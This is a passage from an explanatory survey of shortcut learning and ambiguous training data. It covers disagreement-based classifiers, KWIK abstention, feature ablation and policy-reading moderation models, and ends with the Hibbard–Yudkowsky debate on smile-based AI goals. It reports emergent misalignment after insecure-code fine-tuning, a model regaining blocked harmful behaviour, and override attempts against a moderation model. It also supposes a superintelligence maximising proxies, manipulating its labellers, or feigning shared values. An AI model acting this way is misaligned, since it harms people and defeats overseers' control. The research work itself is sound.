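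| Vehicles, with a digit that predicts the label | 50.0% | 73.3% |
| Tissue images from a new hospital | 80.3% | 93.1% |
| Everyday objects in a new style of image | 50.4% | 51.1% |

The gains are largest where one obvious shortcut predicts every label. For everyday objects, the difference is no larger than the variation between runs. On the vehicle task, D-BAT's accuracy fell to 58.0 per cent when the unlabelled pictures showed things such as frogs and cats instead of cars and trucks.

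Researchers can also look for alternative rules by modifying a trained network. In *DIVERSE*, Eerlings, Zoomers and colleagues (2026) add small adjustable layers to a network and search the layers' settings for versions that match the original's accuracy but make different predictions, without retraining the original.

### Choosing with a few labels

To choose between the heads, DivDis ranks the unlabelled images by how much the heads' predictions differ. A person labels the top few, and DivDis keeps the head with the highest accuracy on them. With two heads and two classes, one correct label on an image where the heads disagree is enough to pick one. In the face example, once a person labels an image that pairs a smiling face with the word "SAD", the chosen head classifies every other conflicting image by the same rule.

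Labelling random images is less efficient. At a mix rate of 10 per cent, 16 random images have a 19 per cent chance of including no conflicts, in which case the labels would not separate the two rules. Bringing that chance below 5 per cent takes 29 images. But people can label random images before training starts.

Lee and colleagues tested the whole procedure on pictures of waterbirds and landbirds. In the training pictures, waterbirds always appeared against water and landbirds against land. They measured accuracy on the worst-performing combination of bird and background. An ensemble of two independently trained networks scored 34.8 per cent. Adding the selection step raised this only to 36.0 per cent, whereas DivDis reached 82.4 per cent. The few extra labels therefore cannot account for the improvement. They help only if one of the classifiers being compared has learned to recognise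 birds. With 4 labels from the new source, DivDis also did better than two methods that used 128 labels to retrain all or part of a network.

A person may be able to choose between the heads without labelling any new images. On pictures of a digit above a vehicle, a heat map of one labelled image showed that one head responded to the digit and the other to the vehicle. Designers who want to classify vehicles can keep the head that responds to the vehicle.

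DivDis was less successful on photographs of celebrities' faces, where a few training images broke the correlation between label and shortcut. Its accuracy on the worst group was 55.0 per cent. Three competing methods scored between 24.4 and 40.6 per cent on that measure when tuned for average accuracy, but between 64.4 and 81.1 per cent when tuned for the worst group. Tuning for the worst group requires labels for the shortcut, so designers who already know the shortcut may do better with a method that uses that knowledge.

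### How much the classifiers should disagree

The right amount of disagreement depends on the mix rate, which designers usually don't know. If the mix rate is 10 per cent and each class is equally common, the correct classifiers for word and expression have a mutual information of 0.53 bits, out of a possible 1. DivDis penalises this correct pair and pushes the heads towards disagreeing on about half the images. The problem is worse with D-BAT, which rewards disagreement on every image.

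Benoit, Jiang and colleagues (2023), in *Unraveling the Key Components of OOD Generalization via Diversification*, confirmed this on the pictures of digits and vehicles. DivDis did best when the two rules conflicted on half the unlabelled images, and D-BAT when they conflicted on all of them. At other proportions, accuracy fell by up to 30 percentage points.

Daniels and colleagues designed their method, ACE, to encourage disagreement on only some images. Designers first set a lower bound on the mix rate. If the bound is 10 per cent and a batch contains 100 unlabelled images, ACE picks the five most likely to be classified as "happy" by the first head and "sad" by the second, and the five most likely to get the opposite answers. It trains the heads to be more confident in those ten disagreements and leaves the other ninety alone. The two heads start out slightly different by chance, and repeating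 this step can turn those differences into separate concepts.

On six datasets where the shortcut predicted every training label, ACE with a bound of 10 per cent did best at a mix rate of 10 per cent. With a bound of 50 per cent, it did best at mix rates of 50 per cent or more but did poorly below that. On the original bird dataset, where some training pictures break the pattern, ACE's accuracy on the worst group was 70.9 per cent with the higher bound and 53.9 per cent with the lower one. DivDis reached 67.7 per cent, ordinary training 51.1 per cent and D-BAT 33.1 per cent.

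The team proposes estimating the mix rate by raising the bound until the loss on held-out data gets noticeably worse. This worked well on artificial images and moderately well on realistic ones. But they chose the cut-off for "noticeably worse" using the true mix rates and test results, so it may not carry over to other datasets.

### Several adaptations of one deployed network

Test-time adaptation adjusts a network after deployment, using the unlabelled inputs it receives. A common method changes a few of the network's parameters to reduce the entropy of its predictions, $-\sum_c p_c \ln p_c$, where $p_c$ is the probability of class $c$. A two-class prediction of 50 per cent each has an entropy of 0.69, and one of 90 and 10 per cent has an entropy of 0.33. Lower entropy means the network is more confident, but a network that reads words can be as confident as one that recognises expressions.

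Shamsi, Guo and colleagues (2026), in *Multi-Hypothesis Test-Time Adaptation to Mitigate Underspecification*, ran one such method five times on blurred photographs, changing only the random seed. The final entropy was almost the same each time, between 0.241 and 0.249, but accuracy ranged from 32.9 to 45.1 per cent. The run with the lowest entropy had the second-lowest accuracy.

Their remedy, published in July 2026, adapts several copies of the adjustable parameters at once and averages the copies' predictions. An added term in the loss keeps the copies from becoming too similar. The most effective version they tried made the copies respond to different changes in the input. Accuracy improved by 3 to 4 per cent when the inputs mixed several kinds of corruption, and by 2 to 3 per cent when the network adapted to one image at a time. In the one-image setting, simply averaging several copies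 improved one network's accuracy by 2.23 per cent, so much of the benefit may come from averaging.

This makes adaptation more reliable but does not identify the intended rule. If one copy classifies by the word and another by the expression, their average for an image where the two conflict is near 50 per cent. A system could use that result to decide when to ask a person, but the method does not include this step.

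### "I don't know" as an answer

*Knows What It Knows* (2008), by Lihong Li, Michael Littman and Thomas Walsh, gives a stricter account of when a system should ask. In this framework, usually shortened to KWIK, inputs arrive one at a time and an adversary may choose them. For each input, the learner must either give an answer or output "I don't know", in which case it receives the right answer. With high probability, all the answers it gives must be correct, and it may output "I don't know" only a limited number of times.

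If the learner has a finite set $H$ of possible rules that includes the right one, and the answers it receives contain no errors, a simple method meets these requirements. The learner keeps every rule that fits the answers so far. When the remaining rules agree on an input, it gives their answer, which must be correct because the right rule is among them. When they disagree, it abstains, and the answer it then receives eliminates at least one rule. It therefore abstains at most $|H| - 1$ times before only the right rule is left.

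For the four face rules, the limit is three abstentions, but two are enough. A person's answer for a smiling face with the word "SAD" leaves two rules, and an answer for a non-smiling face with the word "HAPPY" then leaves one.

In other cases the learner may need the full number. Suppose exactly one of 10,000 codes opens a lock, and the learner must predict whether each code it sees will work. Each wrong code eliminates only one possibility, so the learner may have to say "I don't know" 9,999 times. A learner that always predicts "won't open" would make at most one mistake. Whether to accept that mistake depends on what happens when the lock opens unexpectedly.

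A learner can need far fewer questions, even with infinitely many possible rules, if the set of rules has a helpful structure. Suppose the labels in the cow-and-camel example were exact scores, each a weighted sum of shape and background. After seeing the score for the input $(1, 3)$, a cow on grass, a KWIK learner could predict the score for any multiple of that input. It would abstain on $(1, -3)$, a cow on sand, and learning that score would then determine both weights. Ordinary class labels give much less information, because many pairs of weights put an image on the same side of the boundary.

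Jessica Taylor and colleagues at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute brought this idea into AI alignment in *Alignment for Advanced Machine Learning Systems* (2016). The first of their eight research topics is inductive ambiguity identification: detecting when the training data do not settle how to classify a new input, and alerting the users. The KWIK guarantee is a natural starting point, but a neural network can represent so many rules that some of them disagree about almost any new input. In the opening email filter example, the eight surviving rules split four to four on every unlabelled message. A KWIK learner with those rules would abstain on each kind of message until it had seen the answer for that kind, so it would memorise the answers without generalising.

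DivDis and ACE avoid constant abstention by keeping only a few rules, but they lose the guarantee. Even when two heads agree about an image, many other rules that fit the labels may classify it differently.

### Conservative concepts and the burrito problem

A system that can't ask every question needs a default answer. Yudkowsky's Arbital page *Conservative concept boundary* proposes defaulting to "no" by having the system learn a rule that is simple but also accepts as few things as possible.

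The page's example is a concept that includes 3, 5, 13 and 19 but not 4, 14 or 28. At least four rules fit:

| Rule | 7 | 9 | 21 |
|---|---|---|---|
| All odd numbers | in | in | in |
| Odd numbers from 3 to 19 | in | in | out |
| Prime numbers from 3 to 19 | in | out | out |
| Only 3, 5, 13 and 19 | out | out | out |

"All odd numbers" is simple but accepts infinitely many numbers that look nothing like the examples. The list of four accepts nothing new, and a list of many more examples would not be simple either. Yudkowsky recommends something like the two rules in between. Given 9, a KWIK learner with these four rules would request a label, whereas a system using the rule for primes would reject it. For the faces, the conservative rule is to answer "happy" only for a smiling face with the word "HAPPY".

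The proposal is for AI systems that make or do things. In the burrito problem, an advanced AI has to make a burrito that is safe to eat after seeing five good burritos and five other objects. None of the other objects is a poisoned burrito, so the simplest rule that separates the two groups may accept a burrito containing botulinum toxin. The designers could add a burrito poisoned with botulinum as a negative example, but the system might still accept one containing ricin or radioactive iodine. A conservative rule would ideally exclude all of these poisons because none of the five good burritos contained anything like them.

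The boundary has to apply to burritos, not pictures of them, since a poisoned burrito can look exactly like a safe one. Yudkowsky also applies the idea to plans. A conservative planner would buy ingredients and cook them instead of building a burrito with nanotechnology, or would at least flag the unusual step for a person to check.

A heavy penalty on false positives, which some readers of the page suggested as an ordinary way to achieve this, cannot separate the four number rules because they all classify the seven labelled numbers correctly. A conservative learner needs a way to count how much each rule would accept among unlabelled things, and that count depends on how the system describes the world. The page offers no algorithm. Another commenter expected machine learning researchers to treat the idea as a form of ambiguity detection and KWIK learning.

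Yudkowsky acknowledges that even a narrow concept might include some dangerous instances, which a powerful optimiser could find. Excluding too much is also a problem, because most unfamiliar things are harmless. In *Learning with Catastrophes* (2016), the AI researcher Paul Christiano instead proposes accepting ordinary mistakes and concentrating on preventing those too serious to happen even once. An adversary searches for situations in which the system would make such a mistake, and the designers train the system on what it finds. The system can still do new things, but its safety depends on the adversary finding the dangerous cases first and on someone recognising them as dangerous.

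### Agents that plan for the worst case

Michael Cohen and Marcus Hutter built caution into an agent's choice of actions in *Pessimism About Unknown Unknowns Inspires Conservatism* (2020). Their agent considers many models of the world that predict the rewards of its actions. It selects models in order of probability, starting with the most probable, until their total probability reaches a chosen level. It then picks the plan with the highest worst-case expected reward across the selected models.

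Suppose an agent has received rewards only when people were smiling and a sign said "HAPPY". It considers two equally probable explanations, that the reward depends on the signs or that it depends on the smiles. It has three options:

| Plan | Reward if signs matter | Reward if smiles matter | Average | Worst case |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Only print signs | 10 | 0 | 5 | 0 |
| Only cheer people up | 0 | 6 | 3 | 0 |
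| Do some of both | 5 | 3 | 4 | 3 |

An agent that maximises the average would print signs. A pessimistic agent would do some of both, creating situations like those that earned rewards in the past.

Pessimism makes the agent explore less, so it can also hand decisions to a mentor, such as a person. Cohen and Hutter prove that a sufficiently pessimistic agent is very unlikely to cause a kind of event that has never happened before, even if the designers never listed it. The agent's performance eventually matches or exceeds the mentor's, while the probability that it defers to the mentor falls towards zero. The proof assumes that one of the agent's models is correct, and the agent is an idealisation that would need far too much computation to build.

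### When the right rule is missing

A KWIK learner has the same weakness. If its set of rules doesn't include a correct one, the remaining rules can agree on a wrong answer, and the learner will give that answer without asking. The audits by Khanzadeh and colleagues produced false guarantees for the same reason.

With DivDis and D-BAT, neither classifier may have learned the intended concept, and then no number of labels can select it. Benoit and colleagues found that this risk depends heavily on the network's architecture and earlier training. Replacing the best combination of the two with the second best reduced accuracy by up to 20 percentage points on standard tests. With the labelled data fixed, they could choose unlabelled images that made one architecture succeed and another do no better than chance, then reverse the result with different images. They saw no meaningful improvement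 from keeping more than two classifiers.

Classifiers can also disagree for irrelevant reasons. If the unlabelled photographs are slightly sharper than the labelled ones, a second network could classify the less sharp photographs by background and give the opposite answer on the sharper ones. It would fit every label and disagree with the first network on every unlabelled photograph without learning anything about animals. Pagliardini and colleagues warn that D-BAT fails when telling labelled and unlabelled images apart is easier than learning a different feature, and Daniels and colleagues report a similar limitation for ACE.

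The unlabelled inputs must also include the relevant conflicts. If one image in a million shows a conflict, a collection of 10,000 has about a 1 per cent chance of including one. This is partly why HappyFaces includes tests at mix rates down to zero. Its creators hope methods will eventually need only a single conflicting image, or an imagined one.

Finally, some decisions cannot wait for an answer. At 45 miles per hour, a car travels 20 metres in the one second that Uber's software in Tempe allowed for a recheck. A pedestrian detector can store queries for engineers to answer later, but the car needs a default action in the meantime. Braking whenever two classifiers disagree would make pedestrians safer only if disagreements were rare enough that the car did not keep stopping in traffic.

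## A profession classifier corrected without new labels

Asking a person about disputed images works only if someone has images on which the candidate rules disagree. Marks, Rager and colleagues (2024), in *Sparse Feature Circuits*, corrected a classifier without such inputs. They examined the trained network's internal features, judged which were irrelevant to the task, and switched those off.

### Male professors and female nurses

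The training set contained biographies of only male professors and female nurses, taken from Bias in Bios, a collection of short professional biographies. A classifier could therefore predict every label correctly from either profession or gender. The designers wanted it to use profession. Group-robust training cannot help because there are no female professors or male nurses to give more weight to.

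The classifier is a weighted sum of activations, the numbers that Pythia-70M, a small language model, computes on the way to its output. Marks and colleagues tested the classifier on equal numbers of male professors, female professors, male nurses and female nurses. Its predictions matched the person's profession in 61.9 per cent of cases and their gender (professor for men, nurse for women) in 87.4 per cent.

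### Splitting activations into features

A single number inside a language model, often called a neuron, tends to respond to many unrelated things, so a person who inspects it learns little. A sparse autoencoder is a second network that rewrites a list of activations $x$ as a sum of a few directions:

$$x = \sum_i f_i v_i + b + \epsilon$$

Each direction $v_i$ is a feature, $f_i$ measures how active the feature is, $b$ is a constant, and $\epsilon$ is the part of $x$ that the sum does not reproduce. The autoencoder has 64 times as many features as $x$ has numbers. Training minimises the size of $\epsilon$ plus 0.1 times the total activity of the features, which pushes most of them to zero on any word. In Pythia-70M, between 3 and 215 features were active on average, depending on the part of the network.

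This training uses ordinary text and no labels. The hope is that each rarely active feature will stand for one recognisable thing. On a scale from 0 to 100, crowdworkers rated the interpretability of the 30 most influential features in the biography task at 81.5 on average, compared with 36.0 for the most influential neurons.

### Measuring what a feature does

To find the features the classifier relies on, Marks and colleagues estimated how much the loss would rise if each feature were set to zero. For example, in the cow-and-camel unit, with weights of 0.5 for shape and 1.5 for background, a cow on grass has a score of 5 and a loss of 0.007. Setting the background to zero lowers the score to 0.5 and raises the loss by 0.467. Setting the shape to zero raises the loss by only 0.004, so the background matters about a hundred times as much.

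Repeating this for every feature takes too long, so researchers often estimate the effect by multiplying the gradient of the loss by the size of the change. For the background, that gives 0.03 instead of 0.467, because the loss is nearly flat when the unit is already confident. Marks and colleagues averaged the gradient at ten points between the feature's actual value and zero. In the cow example, this gives 0.55, which is much closer to 0.467.

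### Sixty-seven judgements

The method found 67 features that mattered to the biography classifier. For each one, the researchers read the passages of general text that activated it most strongly and looked at which words became more or less likely when they switched it off. They judged 55 of the 67 irrelevant to profession. Some of these promoted female-associated language in biographies of women. The researchers set the 55 features to zero. In a further version, they also retrained the classifier on the same ambiguous biographies with those features still off.

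The figures below are accuracies on the balanced set. The ideal is 50 per cent for gender, which would mean the answers contain no information about gender.

| Method | Profession | Gender | Worst of the four groups |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original classifier | 61.9% | 87.4% | 24.4% |
| Concept bottleneck | 83.3% | 60.1% | 67.7% |
| Features switched off by hand | 88.5% | 54.0% | 76.0% |
| The same, then retrained | 93.1% | 52.0% | 89.0% |
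| 55 neurons chosen using balanced labels | 75.5% | 73.2% | 41.5% |
| 55 features chosen using balanced labels | 88.5% | 54.3% | 62.9% |
| Trained on balanced labels | 93.0% | 49.4% | 91.9% |

The concept bottleneck is an earlier method that lets a classifier see only how closely a text matches a list of concepts.

The four groups are equally large, so the first two columns also give the average accuracy on the two groups missing from training, which is the profession figure minus the gender figure, plus 50. The original classifier was right about only 24.5 per cent of female professors and male nurses, the two missing groups. Switching off the features raised this to 84.5 per cent, and retraining to 91.1. Accuracy on male professors and female nurses fell from 99.3 to 92.5 per cent, as one would expect if gender had been helping the classifier with those groups, and retraining raised it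 to 95.1.

With the background held at zero, retraining corrects the cow-and-camel unit even though it uses the same ambiguous data that produced the wrong rule. The unit starts by giving a cow on sand a score of 0.5, which is correct but low in confidence. Further training can then lower the loss only by raising the shape weight.

For this classifier, choosing features by hand worked as well on profession as choosing them with the help of balanced labels, and better on the worst group. But the researchers had planted the shortcut themselves, so they knew what to look for, and gender is easy to recognise in text. A feature that responded to the habits of one hospital's X-ray department would be harder to spot. The method also leaves in place any gender information in $\epsilon$, which accounted for 1 to 15 per cent of the variation in Pythia-70M's activations.

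### Other autoencoders, and an unreliable score

How well the correction works depends on the autoencoder. *Decoding Dark Matter* (2024) repeats the experiment with autoencoders specialised for rarer concepts. Before retraining, accuracy on the worst group rose from 76.0 to 88.5 per cent. In a second comparison, the general autoencoder did much worse. Gender accuracy stayed at 68.2 per cent, and accuracy on the worst group was 48.6 per cent before retraining and 57.1 per cent after. With the specialised autoencoder, accuracy on the worst group was 78.8 per cent before retraining and 88.5 per cent after.

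Other researchers automated the procedure to compare autoencoders. In *Evaluating Sparse Autoencoders on Targeted Concept Erasure Tasks* (2024), a language model chooses the features in place of a person, or a classifier trained to detect gender does. The score is the share of the gap that the correction closes:

$$S = \frac{A_{\text{corrected}} - A_{\text{original}}}{A_{\text{balanced}} - A_{\text{original}}}$$

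where each $A$ is accuracy on profession. The hand-made correction, before retraining, scores $(88.5 - 61.9)/(93.0 - 61.9) = 0.86$. *SAEBench* (2025), a widely used set of tests for autoencoders, adopted a version of this score.

Chanin (2026) audited the score in *Are Sparse Autoencoder Benchmarks Reliable?* and concluded that it should not be used for this purpose. On a standard autoencoder for Google's Gemma-2-2b model, the score averaged 0.17 with ten features switched off and 0.35 with 500. With 500 features, the score fell as the autoencoders trained for longer, which would imply that training makes them worse. On artificial data where the true features are known, better autoencoders got lower scores when the test removed many features. These findings don't undermine the original result, in which people chose the features and measured the outcome directly. But a designer with a new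 classifier cannot reliably use this score to tell which autoencoder will expose the classifier's shortcut.

### Removing a concept during training

Concept ablation fine-tuning (CAFT), which Helena Casademunt and colleagues introduced in 2025, removes the unwanted concept during training. Researchers first identify directions in the activations that represent the concept. They then delete the part of each activation along those directions as the model trains, so it cannot lower its loss by using them.

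One of the main tests uses a language model trained to write insecure code. Such training can also make a model give harmful answers to unrelated questions, an effect called emergent misalignment. Gilligan-Lee, Egan and colleagues (2026), in *Unsupervised Identification and Removal of Spurious Correlations During Fine-Tuning*, treat this as a shortcut problem. Every training example contains an insecure program and also reads like the work of a malicious programmer, so the data don't determine whether the model should learn to write insecure code or to behave maliciously. In earlier research, models trained on the same code presented as teaching material did not give the harmful answers.

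Gilligan-Lee and colleagues compared CAFT's published results with those of their own method, GRASP, on a model with 32 billion parameters. The task here is to write insecure code, so a higher task score means that the model learned what the training data taught:

| Method | Harmful answers to general questions | Task score |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary fine-tuning | 4.0% | 93.9% |
| CAFT, directions from principal components | 0.5% | 84.8% |
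| CAFT, directions from a sparse autoencoder | 2.4% | 87.3% |
| GRASP | 0.0% | 92.3% |

These figures for harmful answers leave out incoherent responses. With those included, the figure for ordinary fine-tuning is 59.1 per cent, and GRASP's is still zero.

They object that when CAFT deletes a concept, it also deletes any legitimate use of it. A medical classifier might need to use a patient's sex, for example, even if it should not use sex to guess who is a nurse. GRASP is meant to prevent only new reliance on the concept. It first trains the model normally and finds the strongest direction in the resulting change to each set of weights. It then retrains from the original model, subtracting that direction from every gradient.

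The method doesn't require anyone to name the concept, but it assumes that the shortcut dominates the change and that the task is spread over many weaker directions. The cow-and-camel unit doesn't meet these assumptions. All its gradients point along $(1, 3)$, which mixes shape and background, so subtracting that direction would stop the unit from learning anything. Gilligan-Lee and colleagues suggest that people inspect the direction before deciding to remove it, but this again requires someone to recognise the shortcut. The correction was also less complete on a model trained on financial advice from mostly right-leaning writers. Ordinary training raised the probability of a right-leaning answer on other political topics from 0.34 to 0.47. A variant of CAFT lowered it to 0.46, and GRASP lowered it to 0.40.

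A model can also find a way around a blocked feature. In *BLOCK-EM*, Ustaomeroglu and Qu (2026) chose 20 autoencoder features that could both cause and suppress harmful answers when turned up or down. While training a model to give bad financial advice, they added a penalty whenever one of these features moved further in the harmful direction than it did in the original model. The strongest penalty cut harmful answers to unrelated questions from 40 to 2.8 per cent, but 12 per cent of answers were then incoherent. A milder penalty cut harmful answers by an average of 93 per cent across six kinds of training data, with little loss of quality.

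With more passes through the same data, the harmful answers gradually came back. Ustaomeroglu and Qu searched the model again and found new features in the same layer that could also control the behaviour. Blocking both sets kept the rate of harmful answers lower. This is a serious problem for any fixed list of forbidden features, because the training data still reward the shortcut and gradient descent keeps pushing the model towards it.

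### Features with the wrong label

In *Making Clinical Language Models Auditable*, Mu and Chen (2026) applied the idea to a classifier that predicts from hospital discharge notes whether a patient will die within 30 days. It might use templates, separators and other record-keeping habits. The autoencoder had 8,192 features, too many for a person to read, so a language model labelled each one three times. Mu and Chen suppressed a feature during training only if the model labelled it all three times as an artefact of formatting or of removing patients' names, and as unrelated to death.

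The study tested two networks with two kinds of autoencoder at two depths. For ClinicalBERT, suppression improved the AUC in all four settings, with the largest gain from 0.832 to 0.858. Deleting the visible artefacts from the notes before training gave an AUC of 0.855. For Clinical-Longformer, suppression lowered the AUC in three of the four settings. Blocking an equal number of features related to death made ClinicalBERT worse, so the choice of features mattered. The purpose of removing the artefacts is to make the classifier work in hospitals with different templates, but the study did not test this because all the notes came from one institution.

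No clinician checked the labels. Requiring three matching answers filters out guesses that vary from run to run, but it does not catch a mistake the language model makes every time. Some cases are also unclear to people. One of the most influential features left in a version of the classifier responded to mentions of discharge and lowered the predicted risk. The feature could reflect the patient's recovery or just the way the hospital words its notes.

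### Classifiers that read a written policy

Inspecting a classifier's features can show its designers what it should ignore. They could also state the task in words to a large language model, which can read an instruction such as "label a person by occupation, whatever their gender". That instruction distinguishes classifying by occupation from classifying by gender. No number of biographies of male professors and female nurses could do so, because both rules give those biographies the same labels.

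Companies now use this approach to moderate content. OpenAI's *Introducing gpt-oss-safeguard* (2025) presents two models, with 120 and 20 billion parameters. Each takes a policy and a piece of content, writes out its reasoning, and then gives a decision. An ordinary moderation classifier never sees the policy and has to infer it from labelled examples. With gpt-oss-safeguard, a developer who wants a different rule can edit the policy without retraining the model. OpenAI's *Helping developers build safer AI experiences for teens* (March 2026) added ready-written policies for protecting teenagers.

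Newer systems work in similar ways. NVIDIA's model in *Nemotron 3.5 Content Safety Moderator* (2026) accepts a policy in free text and can either answer at once or first explain which categories the content violates. In *Can Foundation Models Moderate Online Content?* (2026), Mistral's Shieldstral answers one question at a time. The researchers gave it the whole policy and asked ten questions about each social media post, each about whether the post should get a particular label. If every score was below 0.5, the post counted as safe. Otherwise it got the label with the highest score.

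For gpt-oss-safeguard, the accuracy figures are in OpenAI's *Performance and baseline evaluations of gpt-oss-safeguard-120b and gpt-oss-safeguard-20b* (2025). In the hardest test, the model received several policies at once and had to match the reference label for every one. The F1 scores in the other two columns combine the share of flagged items that deserved it with the share of harmful items that the model caught:

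| Model | All policies correct | F1, OpenAI's 2022 moderation set | F1, ToxicChat |
|---|---|---|---|
| gpt-oss-safeguard-120b | 46.3% | 82.9% | 79.3% |
| gpt-oss-safeguard-20b | 43.6% | 82.9% | 79.9% |
| OpenAI's internal version | 52.2% | 82.8% | 81.3% |
| GPT-5 with reasoning | 43.2% | 79.8% | 81.0% |
| gpt-oss-120b, without the extra training | 32.5% | 80.4% | 76.7% |

Low scores in the first column can hide much higher accuracy on each policy. A model that was right 86 per cent of the time on each of five policies, with independent errors, would get all five right only 47 per cent of the time. But the gap between the first and last rows shows that how well a model reads a policy depends on its training. OpenAI trained its internal version by rewarding it for agreeing with human experts, so labelled examples still influence how the model reads policies.

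OpenAI also acknowledges that classifiers trained on tens of thousands of good labels can still outperform gpt-oss-safeguard. The model may misapply the policy, or the labellers may draw distinctions that the policy doesn't mention. To limit cost, OpenAI often uses small, fast classifiers to decide which content should go to the larger model. If one of these has learned a shortcut, the content it misses is never checked against the policy. Some developers still use classifiers that don't receive the policy at run time. *Iris Content Guard* (2026) compares a classifier of this kind with six models that receive its 14-category policy as text.

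### Gaps in the text

A written policy can specify that biographies be classified by profession rather than gender, but this helps only if the model follows it. The model's explanation is weak evidence that it does, because OpenAI warns that the reasoning can include invented material, such as rules from a policy that nobody supplied. Testers can check more directly by changing "he" to "she" in a biography and seeing whether the label changes. The text being classified can also contain instructions, which the model might follow instead of the policy. When OpenAI tested the models as chatbots, which is not their intended use, the smaller one resisted a user's attempts to override its instructions only 51 per cent of the time.

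Even a perfect reader would have to interpret a policy that says "label by occupation." For example, a woman might have worked as a nurse for ten years and now hold a university chair in nursing. The policy does not determine whether she is a professor or a nurse. The training examples didn't either, and neither would a list of relevant features, since teaching and nursing are both relevant to profession.

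*Statutory Construction and Interpretation for Artificial Intelligence* (2025) points out that ambiguity can enter when people write a rule and again when someone applies it, even if the rule is well written. Tests of AI systems may understate this problem because, according to *DRIP-R* (2026), the policies in existing benchmarks for AI agents are usually shorter and cleaner than the documents organisations use.

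Ambiguity also makes accuracy harder to interpret. *Policy Loopholes in Agent Evaluation* (2026) examines tests in which AI agents handle customer requests under a company's rules. Some rules had several defensible readings, but the tests accepted one answer and counted the rest as errors. This lowered scores on airline tasks but not on retail ones, possibly because the retail software prevented most of the disputed actions. Some of gpt-oss-safeguard's errors could likewise be reasonable readings that differ from the reference label, though the number cannot be determined from OpenAI's figures.

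Designers can look for gaps in a policy much as DivDis looks for images on which two classifiers disagree. In *A Contextual Measure of Ambiguity in Prescriptive Text* (2026), a language model receives two versions of a policy and writes short scenarios that comply with one and violate the other. The paper measures a policy's ambiguity by how much different raters would disagree about such scenarios. For the biographies, this method might produce the case of the professor of nursing, and the designers could add a sentence saying that a person's current job decides the label. They would then have to decide how to label someone who teaches on weekdays and works hospital shifts at weekends.

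## A smile recogniser as the source of an AI's goals

A moderation classifier labels whatever people post. Its errors become much more dangerous if a second system searches for the inputs that score highest. The best-known dispute about this danger concerns a proposal in the computer scientist Bill Hibbard's 2001 article *Super-intelligent Machines*.

Hibbard wanted to give intelligent machines emotions that would make them care about people, rather than restrain them with laws. Engineers would first train fairly simple machines to recognise happiness and unhappiness in human faces, voices and body language, then hard-wire the result into more intelligent machines as their basic values. Human happiness would reinforce a machine's behaviour, and unhappiness would discourage it. The machines would also learn to predict people's future happiness and would value those predictions.

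### Yudkowsky's objection

In a draft book chapter circulated in 2006, Yudkowsky asked whether a machine with these values would fill the galaxy with "tiny molecular pictures of smiley-faces". He gave the full argument two years later in the essay *Magical Categories*, which also contains the tank story and the count of possible image classifiers.

Suppose the recogniser is trained on three smiles as positive examples and some frowns, cats, a boat and a car as negative ones. The machine that uses it later becomes far more capable than people, can build objects molecule by molecule, and must classify a new human smile, more cats, some galaxies and some molecular smiley faces. A rule that accepts only the human smile fits every training label, but so does a rule that also accepts the molecular faces.

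People find the right answer obvious, but Yudkowsky argues that they draw on more than the pictures to reach it. They reject the molecular face because they don't want a machine to make such things. Someone sorting artworks would say that the Mona Lisa is smiling, though she is only paint. What counts as a smile therefore depends on what the classification is for. New technology can also raise questions that no old example covers. For instance, pictures of living and dead people in ancient Greece could not settle whether to switch off the life support of a patient with severe brain damage, because nobody then was on life support.

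He attributes the mistake to two habits. People apply their values to borderline cases without noticing, so they underestimate how complicated their concept is. They also expect a machine to dismiss any option they would find stupid, although the machine ranks its options by how its recogniser scores them.

Early testing would not reveal the problem, because a weak machine can produce smiles only by pleasing people and so never makes a molecular face for anyone to label. Yudkowsky (2006) argued in an email to Hibbard that once the machine could make such faces, a vast number of tiny smiles would outweigh the programmers' frowns.

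### Hibbard's reply

Hibbard (2006) made three complaints about the draft chapter in *Re: Two draft papers*, which he sent to several mailing lists. He said he had never proposed using neural networks like the Army's supposed tank detector. He argued that engineers able to build a superintelligence could also build a recogniser more accurate than any human, which would not mistake a molecular picture for a person. He also said he had replaced the 2001 proposal with a better one.

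Hibbard (2006), in *Reply to AIRisk*, added that reinforcement learning is a general framework rather than a particular algorithm, and that it separates a machine's motives from its means of achieving them. He also accused Yudkowsky of contradictory assumptions, because the machine in the story is intelligent enough to control the galaxy but cannot tell a tiny smiley face from a human one.

Yudkowsky answered that telling two things apart is different from classifying them as people want. Any program can detect that two pictures differ by comparing their pixels. A superintelligence would know that molecular faces are not human faces, but could still count both as positive examples. Later in the exchange, Yudkowsky (2006) wrote that even a planet-sized network would have repeated the tank detector's mistake if it had learned from the same photographs.

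This answers the charge of contradiction. Hibbard was still right about the particular example, because including a few smiley faces among the negative examples would probably teach a network to reject them. But designers would have to think of every such object in advance, as with the poisons in the burrito problem.

### A wrong recogniser or a wrong target

Yudkowsky made a separate objection that would apply even if the recogniser classified every face exactly as Hibbard would. A powerful enough machine could fix people's faces into permanent smiles and then make copies of them. The designers would have chosen the wrong thing to maximise, because a smile is only evidence of happiness.

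Hibbard had meant the machines to value happiness, not smiles, and in the emails he listed conditions for a fair test of his ideas. The machine should treat a dead person as maximally unhappy, so that it has no motive to kill unhappy people. It should combine people's happiness in a way, such as averaging, that gives it no reason to change the number of people. It should weight unhappiness more heavily than happiness, and it should model what makes each person happy in the long term.

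Hibbard's conditions rule out some terrible ways to pursue happiness, but the first requires the machine to recognise people and their emotions as accurately as any human. Yudkowsky's main objection was that training might not achieve this. If the machine counts the wrong objects as happy people, a careful rule for averaging happiness does not help.

Hibbard's revised proposal, from 2004, deals more directly with the recogniser. The machine would keep learning to recognise humans and their happiness, rather than use a recogniser fixed in advance. Agreement from the humans it currently recognised would reinforce this learning, so new cases would receive new labels. Yudkowsky saw no relevant difference, because the machine would also need to recognise agreement. It might fill space with tiny speakers that repeat "Yes! Good job!" The revision is an improvement as long as real people supply the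 labels and the machine can't replace or manipulate them. Hibbard acknowledged that his approach still depended on solving several open problems.

### What networks learned about faces

Deep networks have since learned to recognise and draw faces extremely well, which some critics count against Yudkowsky. *Counterarguments to the basic AI x-risk case* (Grace, 2022) addresses a related essay in which he argued that human values are fragile. If designers left out boredom, for example, a powerful machine might fill the future with repetitions of one excellent moment. Grace replies that faces are fragile too, since a face without a nose looks badly wrong, yet networks that generate faces almost never leave out the nose. A child drawing from memory might forget the nose, and a person writing down human values from memory might forget boredom, but a network that learns from many examples makes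 much smaller errors.

Grace adds that small errors may be tolerable. People's values differ, so a machine whose values fell within the human range might be no worse in charge than a human stranger. More training data should also shrink the error, unless training produces a system that only pretends to share its designers' values.

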